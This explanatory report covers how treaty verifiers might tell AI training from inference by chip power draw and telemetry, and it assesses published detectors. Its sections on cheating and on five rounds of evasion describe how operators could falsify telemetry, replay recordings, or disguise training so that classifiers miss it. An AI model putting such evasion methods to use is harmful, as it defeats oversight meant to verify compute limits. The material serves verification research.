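# Telling AI training from inference by power draw for treaty verification, and how well the method resists evasion

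## What a treaty verifier needs to know about an AI chip

Classifying AI workloads by power draw means working out what an AI chip is doing from the electricity it uses. Its developers mainly intend it for treaty verification. An international agreement could forbid large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and still let countries run the models they already have. The same chips do both kinds of work, often in the same building, so an inspector can learn little about compliance by counting chips. The chips' owner will also be reluctant to reveal its code, data or model contents, which may be trade or military secrets, so the inspector needs a way to distinguish training from ordinary use from the outside.

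Power draw might show whether a chip is training a model or running inference, because training goes through a heavier and more regular cycle of computation. Researchers usually call the party that runs the chips the operator, and the party that checks them without trusting the operator's word the verifier. Most experiments on the method date from 2026, and the hard part is telling training from inference when the operator tries to hide the difference.

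### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the chip runs the tokens through the layers, multiplying by the weights, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Inference is running a finished model in this way. It uses only forward passes and does not change the weights.

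Inference on a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, in one dense burst of arithmetic, because they are all available at the start. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token needs a separate pass through the model, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. A single chatbot service therefore puts two quite different loads on a chip.

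Training begins with the same forward pass and adds two steps, a backward pass and an optimizer update. After the forward pass, the chip compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and computes the loss, a single number that measures the error. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer update then changes the weights. In the simplest version, a weight w with gradient g becomes w − ηg, where η is a small step size. Commonly used optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight they train, so an update reads and writes a lot of memory but does relatively little arithmetic. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. The detector in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*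 (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) relies on the fact that inference has neither a backward pass nor an optimizer update.

Training also takes more arithmetic than inference. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice that, so training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP. A model with 70 billion weights that learns from 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the extra work as a physical constraint on cheating, because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, however the program is arranged. That is true per token, but a verifier measures power, which is energy per second. An operator who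 can accept the delay can train slowly enough that a chip draws no more power than one busy with inference.

Full fine-tuning takes a finished model and updates all its weights on new data. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, of sizes d × r and r × k, to a d × k weight matrix in the model, and trains only those two matrices. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, full fine-tuning updates about 16.8 million numbers for that weight matrix, while LoRA updates about 131,000, less than 1% as many. LoRA's optimizer update is correspondingly brief, which makes it the hardest form of training to detect.

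### Who wants the distinction

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made the first detailed proposal for checking compliance with AI rules through the chips used in training. The proposal is based on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and since 1970 international inspectors have checked which one a country is using them for. Shavit focuses on training because it leaves a large physical footprint. Once a forbidden model exists, anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

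In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, developers would keep a transcript of every training run, and inspectors would confirm, without seeing the confidential contents, that the transcripts accounted for the snapshots. This would give a verifier far more detailed evidence than power readings, which the design does not use, but it depends on security features that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked. Measurements from outside the chip look attractive largely because they could cover hardware that already exists.

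Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) later distinguished building an unauthorized data centre from carrying out an unauthorized training run in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They noted that a verifier needs methods to detect the second violation even in facilities it already knows about. Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered that case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for an agreement between states such as the US and China. They thought classifying a chip's work from its power consumption was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples. The 2026 experiments in effect test that judgement.

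*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed description of a treaty that would need to distinguish training from inference. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that regards superhuman AI as an extinction risk. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that predate the agreement could still run, but further training on them could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters as a training run, including fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning.

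The draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) to be in a declared facility. This limit follows from the draft's thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. At the efficiency the draft assumes, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so they would reach the lower threshold in a week but take two years to reach the higher one. Inside declared facilities, the draft lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among several ways to check what chips are doing. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, so a weak detector would also stop lawful inference.

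A reading that shows training also does not prove a violation, since the draft allows runs below 10²² FLOP freely and larger ones with approval. Its significance depends on what the operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes a system in which the operator declares what each chip is running and the verifier checks that it runs nothing else. If a chip is declared for inference only, any training on it breaks the declaration, whatever the size of the run.

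### Thresholds in law, and the absence of a treaty

Compute thresholds already exist in domestic and European law, though with much milder consequences than in the draft treaty.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, rescinded January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer reports the run, and its security and risk practices, to the federal government |
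| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider notifies the European Commission, evaluates the model and reduces its risks |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a "frontier model"; the developer has duties of transparency and incident reporting |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| The same draft, further training of older models | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
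| The same draft, new models | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The three laws attach duties to training but don't cap it, and they rely on developers to report their own compute totals. A power meter would add little to this unless a regulator suspected a developer of leaving runs out.

Compute is a proxy here for the abilities of the finished model, which matter more to lawmakers. Scher and colleagues would rather limit those abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. They therefore propose restricting research on algorithms as well, and letting the treaty body lower the compute thresholds. Lower thresholds would forbid smaller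 and shorter runs, which are harder to detect.

No international limit on AI training appears to be in force in early December 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi have agreed only on a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and on the principle that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In October, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) was still arguing for a US–China deal on the pace of AI development.

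### Who might cheat, and how

Much depends on who is hiding the training. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant from a hardware operator. The tenant rents chips by the hour and controls its own programs, but not the machine's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. The cloud company can read the chips' sensors itself. A tenant who wants to hide a run has to make it look like something else, or spread it over several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report. To detect a run spread this way, each company has to recognize training on its own machines and someone has to add up the results, so detection still depends on telling training from other work.

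The hardware operator, a company or a state, owns the machines, controls all the software on them and decides what runs when. This is the adversary that matters for a treaty, and Scher and Thiergart assume it is a sophisticated state with ample resources. Shavit adds a useful restriction from cryptography by assuming the adversary is "covert", meaning that it breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. This excludes a government that leaves the agreement openly, which no chip monitor will stop.

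An operator can falsify the reading, because the operator controls the software through which an AI chip reports its power, temperature and utilization (its telemetry). As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator could invent the numbers, or play back a recording of permitted work while the chip trains. A better classifier would not help, because its input would be false. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results for hardware operators are conditional on the chip having two protections that do not yet exist in deployable form: sensor readings that the operator cannot alter, and a signed channel that carries them to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp bypass the software with an external probe, a sensor that belongs to the verifier and clamps onto the chip's power cable. This requires physical access to the machines, probably with inspectors on site, and some way of protecting the probe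 from tampering.

Or the operator can leave the reading alone and reshape the work, so that a perfectly accurate measurement misleads. Slowing the training down and mixing it with real inference are examples. A probe is no defence against this by itself, since the chip really does draw the current that the probe records. But reshaping costs something. Researchers express the cost as a throughput penalty, the share of training speed that the operator gives up:

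penalty = 1 − (training tokens per second when disguised ÷ training tokens per second when undisguised)

At a penalty of 50 per cent, the hidden run takes twice as long or needs twice as many chips. An operator can choose a better disguise if it knows more about the detector. A white-box adversary knows the detector's internal workings and can tune its program against them, which is the hardest test of a detector apart from false data.

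### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three rates describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of training recordings that it flags; machine-learning papers also call it recall or sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of recordings of permitted work that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that come from training.

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common training is among the recordings it checks. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, close to what Rahman and Tajdari report for their classifier. If 100 of 10,000 recordings are training, it flags 99 of them but also 297 of the 9,900 permitted recordings, so its precision is 25 per cent. If 6,200 of the 10,000 are training, the same detector raises 6,138 correct alarms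 and 114 false ones, and its precision is 98 per cent.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common training is, and research datasets contain a lot of it. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4 per cent on a collection in which 867 of 1,404 runs, about 62 per cent, were training. In data centres declared for inference, most operators comply most of the time, so training would be rare and most alarms would be false. Detection and false-alarm rates do not depend on the mix of training and inference, so they are better for predicting how a laboratory method would perform under a treaty, provided that the permitted work is similar in both places.

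The two rates also trade off. A typical detector scores each recording and flags those above a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a lower threshold and a cloud company, which has customers to keep, to prefer a higher one. Kimpson sets the threshold using only recordings of declared work, at the score that just 5 per cent of them exceed.

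These rates usually refer to short stretches of signal, often five seconds, but a verifier would be watching for weeks. One chip produces 17,280 five-second recordings a day. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, that comes to about 500 false alarms per chip per day, or half a million in a facility with a thousand chips. No verifier could investigate every flag, so it would have to wait for a series of them. Monitoring for longer also gives the verifier more chances to detect training. A thousand H100s would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and in that time each chip would produce some 200,000 recordings. Even a detector that missed half of them would have ample chances to catch the training run if its misses were random, but they may well not be, because a disguise that works in one recording can work just as well in the next.

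## How training shows up in power draw, and where the line blurs

A detector of this kind works only if training and inference draw power differently. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 700 watts, and Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured 72.5 watts when it was idle. Between those limits, the draw can change within milliseconds, depending on whether the chip is doing arithmetic, moving data to and from its memory or waiting for other chips. A large training run repeats these three activities in a fixed order.

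### One iteration of training

In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of individual Nvidia chips ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In fine-tuning, the forward pass appears as a short interval of high power. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more, because a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward and two going back. The program may repeat both passes on several small batches of data, adding up the gradients, before it updates the weights. It also periodically saves a copy of the model, and power then falls almost to the level of an idle chip with a program loaded.

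Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single H200 and found that, after the forward and backward passes, the optimizer update produces a brief, deep dip in power. They consider this dip the most recognizable part of training. It occurs because memory cannot supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so most of them stand idle. Adam, a widely used optimizer, does only about a dozen operations for each weight, but at 32-bit precision it reads 16 bytes (the weight, its gradient and two running averages) and writes back 12. An H200 can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it needs at least 5.8 milliseconds to update a billion weights this way.

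A dip that short is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own sensor, and they warn that these readings do not resolve changes faster than a tenth of a second and that the sensors on the A100 and H100 sample power only part of the time. The update could take only about 30 milliseconds even with five billion weights, whose values, gradients and averages would fill more than half of an H200's memory.

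Training on many chips adds another dip in power. Each chip computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their gradients before any of them can update its weights. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports, from production data at Microsoft, that chips draw close to their rated power while they compute and close to idle power while they exchange gradients. Most of the swings recur between 0.2 and 3 times a second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80 per cent almost instantly when the exchange begins, so a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The computing phase typically takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

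This rhythm is the training cadence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models it statistically to find it in a whole facility's power consumption. Inference does not create similar patterns at that scale, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Single-chip experiments, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's, show the optimizer's dip but not the training cadence.

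Honest operators also have reasons to remove the cadence, since swings of tens of megawatts can damage generators and destabilize the grid. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, software that runs filler matrix multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops and reduces performance by less than 5 per cent. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that smooths the power drawn from the grid without changing the chips' own draw. A probe on a chip's power cable would still detect the swings if the rack used such a power supply, but Firefly would flatten them at the chip.

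### Prefill and decode

The power that inference draws depends heavily on which phase the chip is in. The difference between the phases comes down to arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

arithmetic intensity = FLOP performed ÷ bytes moved

An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) and move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, a ratio of about 206 FLOP per byte. Work that needs fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth, or memory-bound, while work that needs more is limited by arithmetic, or compute-bound. Prefill is usually compute-bound, because the chip applies each weight it loads to every token in the prompt. Decode for a single user is memory-bound, because the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight it loads, or 1 FLOP per byte.

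On Nvidia chips, the two phases of inference, prefill and decode, are usually easy to tell apart by power draw. *RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 uses 90 per cent of its rated 700 watts during prefill and 34 per cent during decode with few simultaneous requests. On an H200, which has the same power rating, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured 147 to 292 watts during memory-bound decode of models with about 4 billion weights, in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*. Part of that low draw came from their software, which left the chip idle for more than half the time in shorter runs.

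Memory-bound work can still draw a lot of power, because moving data takes energy. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) makes this point from measurements on a laptop chip and an embedded one, where decode drew about as much power as prefill. Among data-centre chips, *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that decode takes 50 to 60 per cent of rated power on the A100 and H100, 75 per cent on SambaNova's chip and 80 per cent on AMD's MI300. On Cerebras's chip, decode takes as much power as prefill. A verifier therefore could not assume that a rule learned from Nvidia chips holds for others.

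Power draw can also be rhythmic during inference. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests at once, the requests tend to start and finish together, and power rises and falls each time a new batch replaces the old one. They call this cycle the inference counterpart of a training iteration. Deep drops in power also occur during inference, since a server with sparse or bursty traffic falls idle between requests.

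### Operation counts and power

The rule that training takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token follows from three matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to get y = Wx. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. In the backward pass, the chip already has g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. It computes Wᵀg, the gradient passed to the previous layer, and gxᵀ, the gradient for W. Each of these products takes as many FLOP as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass needs about 4N. For a model with 13 billion weights, that makes 26 billion FLOP per token forward and 52 billion back. The count leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, which takes more FLOP per token as the text gets longer.

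A chip's power draw at a given moment depends on how many operations it performs and how many bytes it moves per second, whatever they are for. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second could train the 13-billion-weight model on about 5,100 tokens a second or run prefill on about 15,400. The arithmetic would draw roughly the same power in both cases, and a power meter does not measure the threefold difference in tokens processed.

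Even per token, the factor of three holds only when inference runs as efficiently as training. To generate one token for one user, an H100 has to read all 26 billion bytes of the 13-billion-weight model, which takes at least 7.8 milliseconds. At 34 per cent of rated power, that uses about 1.8 joules, while the training run above would use less than 0.14 joules per token at full power. Serving many users together narrows the gap. Wang and colleagues found that going from 1 request at a time to 256 cut the energy per generated token by a factor of between 17 and 72. So anyone who argues from energy that training cannot be hidden behind inference has to specify the kind of inference.

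### Measured power profiles

Two studies measured how much power H100 servers draw. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured an eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained ResNet, an image classifier, with small and large batches, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 as part of a model that answers questions about pictures. They sampled power once a minute, which is far too slow to show individual iterations. Vercellino and colleagues sampled ten times a second on four-chip servers, with workloads that included training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and running inference on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

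| Measured by | Workload | Power per server | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| | ResNet training, small batches | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| | ResNet training, large batches | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| | Llama 2 13B fine-tuning | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| | Stress test of all processors | 8.43 kW | 83% |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Idle | 0.42 kW | 12% |
| | Stable Diffusion training (16 servers) | 0.75–3.0 kW | 21–85% |
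| | Llama 3 70B inference, heavy load | 2.8–2.9 kW | 80–82% |

Latif and colleagues measured whole servers, including fans, while Vercellino and colleagues counted only the processors, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Within each half, power level is a poor indicator of the type of work. Changing only the batch size moved ResNet training by 1.6 kilowatts. Heavily loaded inference drew nearly as much power as the highest peaks of Stable Diffusion training, which came largely when the program paused training to generate images to test the model.

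Vercellino and colleagues used their profiles to simulate whole facilities. A facility full of training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at 73 per cent of its rated power, and one serving Llama 3 peaked at 80 per cent. Better-tuned training would probably have drawn more. But Wang and colleagues found that training and inference have the same power ceiling. Larger models and batches raise power until the chip nears its limit, and after that they only make the job take longer.

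### The arithmetic-intensity sweep

Arithmetic intensity describes the computation more directly than power does, but it did not cleanly separate training from other work when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory. They first established the range of intensities that training occupies, then ran 286 configurations of other work, mostly inference. Of these, 101 (35 per cent) fell within the training range.

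Language-model prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. Image classifiers entered training's range once their batches were large enough, and vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, entered it with a single image. Changing numerical precision also shifted a program's intensity without changing what the program did. Decode, by contrast, stayed memory-bound.

Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for difficult cases, so the 35 per cent does not estimate how often ordinary inference resembles training. They also used small, old models such as GPT-2 and ResNet, and took 32-bit training as their standard, whereas large runs now mostly use lower precision. Still, the overlap is expected from the operation counts. The backward pass uses the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass, so adding it triples the work without producing a distinctive ratio of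 arithmetic to memory traffic. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a detector has to use changes over time.

### Hard cases

Large-batch inference is the most ordinary source of confusion. When a chip decodes for 32 users together, it applies each weight it loads to 32 tokens instead of one, so its arithmetic intensity rises. Ma and colleagues found that with large batches and long answers, an H200 drew close to its full 700 watts during decoding. Operators have good reason to use large batches, since going from 1 request to 32 cut the energy per token more than twentyfold in the same experiments. A well-run inference facility will therefore tend towards the power levels of training even when nobody is trying to disguise anything, so a detector has to rely on the timing of training's passes and weight update.

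LoRA also weakens the timing evidence. The original weights do not change, so the chip can skip the product gxᵀ for them, but it still needs Wᵀg to carry the error back through the layers. This cuts the backward pass from about 4N operations per token to about 2N, so training takes roughly twice as many operations as inference instead of three times as many. The gradient exchange between chips and the optimizer update also shrink.

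Vercellino and colleagues saw regular fluctuations in power draw when they fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with LoRA, and the fluctuations became more pronounced when they used 16 servers instead of 2. But their program split the model among the chips and kept part of it in the servers' ordinary memory, so it had to move a lot of data at every step, regardless of the size of the update. A smaller model that fits on one chip would not need those transfers.

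A program can also run the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update and then discard the new weights, leaving no new model. An operator might do this to test hardware or measure its speed, and one experiment with recordings of approved work uses such a program. Until the weights are discarded, the computation is physically the same as training, so nobody can tell from its power draw whether the operator will keep them.

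Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because much of it is inference. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a scoring procedure grades them, and the program then updates the weights to make the better answers more likely. As *Jet-RL* (2026) explains, developers usually generate the answers with the same software they use to serve customers.

Generation takes up a large part of the run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it took 49 per cent of the average step's duration, and 58 per cent when the model reasoned at greater length. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50 per cent in a small run with a 1.5-billion-weight model on four chips. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses 70 per cent of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and that a single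 round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-weight model. If the same chips then did the update, a verifier taking five-second recordings would get about 200 in a row that contained only inference.

These figures are mostly shares of time, whereas compute thresholds count operations. If the program uses each generated token for one update, a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token for generation and 6N for training, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. It still takes half the time or more because decoding uses the chip's arithmetic circuits poorly. To estimate the size of such a run from hours of chip use, a verifier would need to know how the time was divided between generation and training.

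*ReFlow* (2026) notes that recent systems increasingly generate answers on one set of chips while another set updates the weights. The generating chips never run a backward pass, so a perfect detector attached to one of them would correctly report inference. Yet under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, their work counts as part of a training run.

Power draw can therefore show that a particular chip is repeatedly running forward and backward passes and updating some set of weights. This is enough to show that an operator has broken a promise to run only inference on that chip, although a hardware test that discards its updates would also break the promise. Power draw can't establish that a new model exists or rule out that a chip is contributing to one. To identify the chips that generate outputs for reinforcement learning, a verifier would have to follow the data between machines.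 *Jet-RL* points out that the updated weights normally have to go back to the generating software after every step. That transfer might be easier to detect in network traffic than in power draw.

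## Classifiers that read the chip's own counters

The cheapest way to look for training is to read the telemetry that AI chips already report. Researchers can fit a classifier to labelled examples of these readings. Supercomputer operators and security researchers developed this method to find out what people were running on their machines, before it was proposed for use in a treaty.

### Earlier uses

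In 2014, some researchers were found mining cryptocurrency on a supercomputer owned by the US National Science Foundation. Copos and Peisert (2020) cite this case in *Catch Me If You Can* as a reason to monitor such machines. They connected one power sensor to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran 12 standard scientific programs 50 times each. At best, their classifier recognized a program with 97 per cent precision and a 95 per cent detection rate. They did not test it on users trying to evade detection.

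Criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) describes how to detect this from performance counters, the tallies a processor keeps of events such as memory accesses. The researchers compared 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 ordinary but demanding tasks, including games and video calls, on two laptops. Five seconds of readings were enough for nearly perfect classification. A miner could try to evade detection by slowing down or running extra computations to blur the pattern, but either would reduce the profit, so the researchers assumed that miners wouldn't bother. That assumption is reasonable for criminals but less so for a government that badly wants a forbidden model.

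*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) set up the closest forerunner of training detection, a public contest using 3,430 AI jobs from a university supercomputer. Entrants had to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training from seven readings, including power, taken over one minute. The paper's best classifier used only 28 numbers, which described how the readings varied individually and together. It was right 93 per cent of the time for a minute from the middle of a job, but 82 per cent for the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. Every job was training, so the contest did not test whether such readings could distinguish training from inference.

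Researchers continue this kind of work for reasons unrelated to verification. For example, *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups programs by their spikes in power draw to help supercomputer operators choose clock speed limits.

### What the training classifier measures

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough test so far of detecting training from telemetry. They read nine counters once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the amounts of data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of the server. All Nvidia chips since the Pascal generation of 2016 report these figures, and reading them does not measurably slow the chip. More detailed measurements are available, but Rahman and Tajdari report that one system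 that uses them makes programs run 13 to 54 times slower.

Rahman and Tajdari also describe the counters as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or weights, but a determined analyst could still learn something about the model from them. The MIT contest used similar readings to identify the type of neural network, which an operator might want to keep secret.

Their collection contains 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 are training runs, 352 are inference and 185 are other work, such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs include language models with up to 70 billion weights and use up to eight chips. Of the training runs, 421 are attempts to disguise training as something else. All the runs together took about 117 chip-hours, an average of five minutes each.

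The classifier works with summaries of the readings. For each window of 5 to 60 seconds, Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features. Ordinary statistics, such as the mean and the range, account for 117 of them, 13 for each counter. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself k seconds later:

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) ÷ Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t and x̄ is the mean for the window. If power rises and falls every five seconds, r(5) will be high and r(2) low. The classifier uses autocorrelations of power, chip activity and memory, each at five delays from 1 to 20 seconds. Most of the remaining features describe slower changes, such as how quickly memory fills and how often the chip goes idle.

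Readings taken once a second cannot resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds. They cannot capture much of the repeating pattern of training steps, or the dip in power during an optimizer update, which lasts only tens of milliseconds. The classifier must therefore recognize training mainly by slower changes, and some of these may be peculiar to small experiments. One feature is meant to detect the rhythm of epochs, or complete passes through the training data. An epoch can take seconds on a small dataset, but a large language model typically goes through most of its data only once. Other features describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds, which is a tenth of a five-minute run but a negligible part of a 12-day run.

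### A random forest in two stages

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the chip was idle for more than a tenth of the time. The program fits each tree to a different random sample of the examples and combines the trees' results. The forest was 98.2 per cent accurate with all 166 features, compared with 89.8 per cent for logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight for each. This suggests that combinations of features reveal training better than any single feature does.

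For actual monitoring, Rahman and Tajdari propose two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. If it classifies the work as AI, the second classifies it as training or inference, using only the shape and timing of the signals and ignoring absolute levels such as average power, peak memory and clock speed.

They dropped the levels because a classifier that used them might memorize the power draw of particular models and chips, and then fail on new ones. Levels are also easy for an operator to imitate, and the sweep of arithmetic intensities showed that they are a poor guide to training. But they do help separate AI from physics simulations or rendering, so the forest that makes this distinction still uses them. This leaves a gap, because a training run that passed for a physics simulation would never reach the forest that detects training.

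### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar work

To test the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and classified each group with a forest trained on the other four. With 30-second windows, the detection rate was 98.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 3.06 per cent. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed overall accuracy.

This test included almost all the disguised runs, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Each disguised program ran about seven times on average, so the classifier's training examples usually included other runs of the program being tested. The 98.9 per cent is therefore a detection rate for work the verifier has seen before.

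The classifier was also tested on each chip model in turn after all of that model's recordings had been left out of training. Accuracy was 100 per cent on eight of the nine models and above 99 per cent on the B200. This is useful for a verifier, who may not have labelled recordings from every chip that an operator owns. It depends on training with a variety of chips, since classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance.

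The classifier has more difficulty with new software than with new hardware. When the researchers left out one chip model, the classifier could still learn from many of the same programs running on the other eight models. When they instead left out one ordinary program at a time, with no disguised runs, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent.

### If one window in a thousand is training

Among chips declared for inference, where training would be rare, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would cause serious trouble. If one window in 1,000 comes from hidden training, a million windows include 1,000 of training, and the classifier flags 989 of them. It also flags 3.06 per cent of the other 999,000, which is 30,569. Only 989 of the 31,558 alarms are correct, or about 3 per cent. In general,

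precision = dp ÷ (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of windows that are training. For even half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of what Rahman and Tajdari achieved.

A classifier that misreads a program once will probably misread it again. Most false alarms would then come from a few kinds of inference that looked like training for hours, and waiting for several alarms in a row would not remove them. Waiting would help if mistakes were independent from one window to the next. Three consecutive windows of permitted work would then all raise alarms less than 3 times in 100,000, and about 97 per cent of triple alarms would be correct, assuming that the hidden training came in unbroken stretches.

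Rahman and Tajdari seem to have met this problem, because one of their last improvements was to add more recordings of ordinary inference with large language models. They acknowledge that their collection still has no examples of inference for many users at once. Serving many users at once is the main business of a commercial inference facility, and the large batches involved can bring power draw close to training levels. The false-alarm rate in such a facility could be well above 3 per cent, and it is probably the most important number the study does not measure.

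### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari spent much of the study testing the classifier against programs written to evade it. In each of five rounds, they wrote new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how many it caught, and then retrained it with recordings of those disguises added to its examples, sometimes giving it new features as well. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

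They also ran a leave-one-strategy-out test. For each family of disguises, they fitted a classifier to ordinary work and the other families, then tested it on the family they had left out. The table compares these results with those of the classifier that existed when each disguise first appeared. Each range covers the strategies within one round.

| Round | General kind of disguise | Caught by the existing classifier | Caught after refitting without that strategy |
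|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations of methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100 per cent of the time in every round. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forest of 400 deep trees can come close to memorizing its examples, and a verifier is unlikely to have recordings of a disguise that a state developed in secret.

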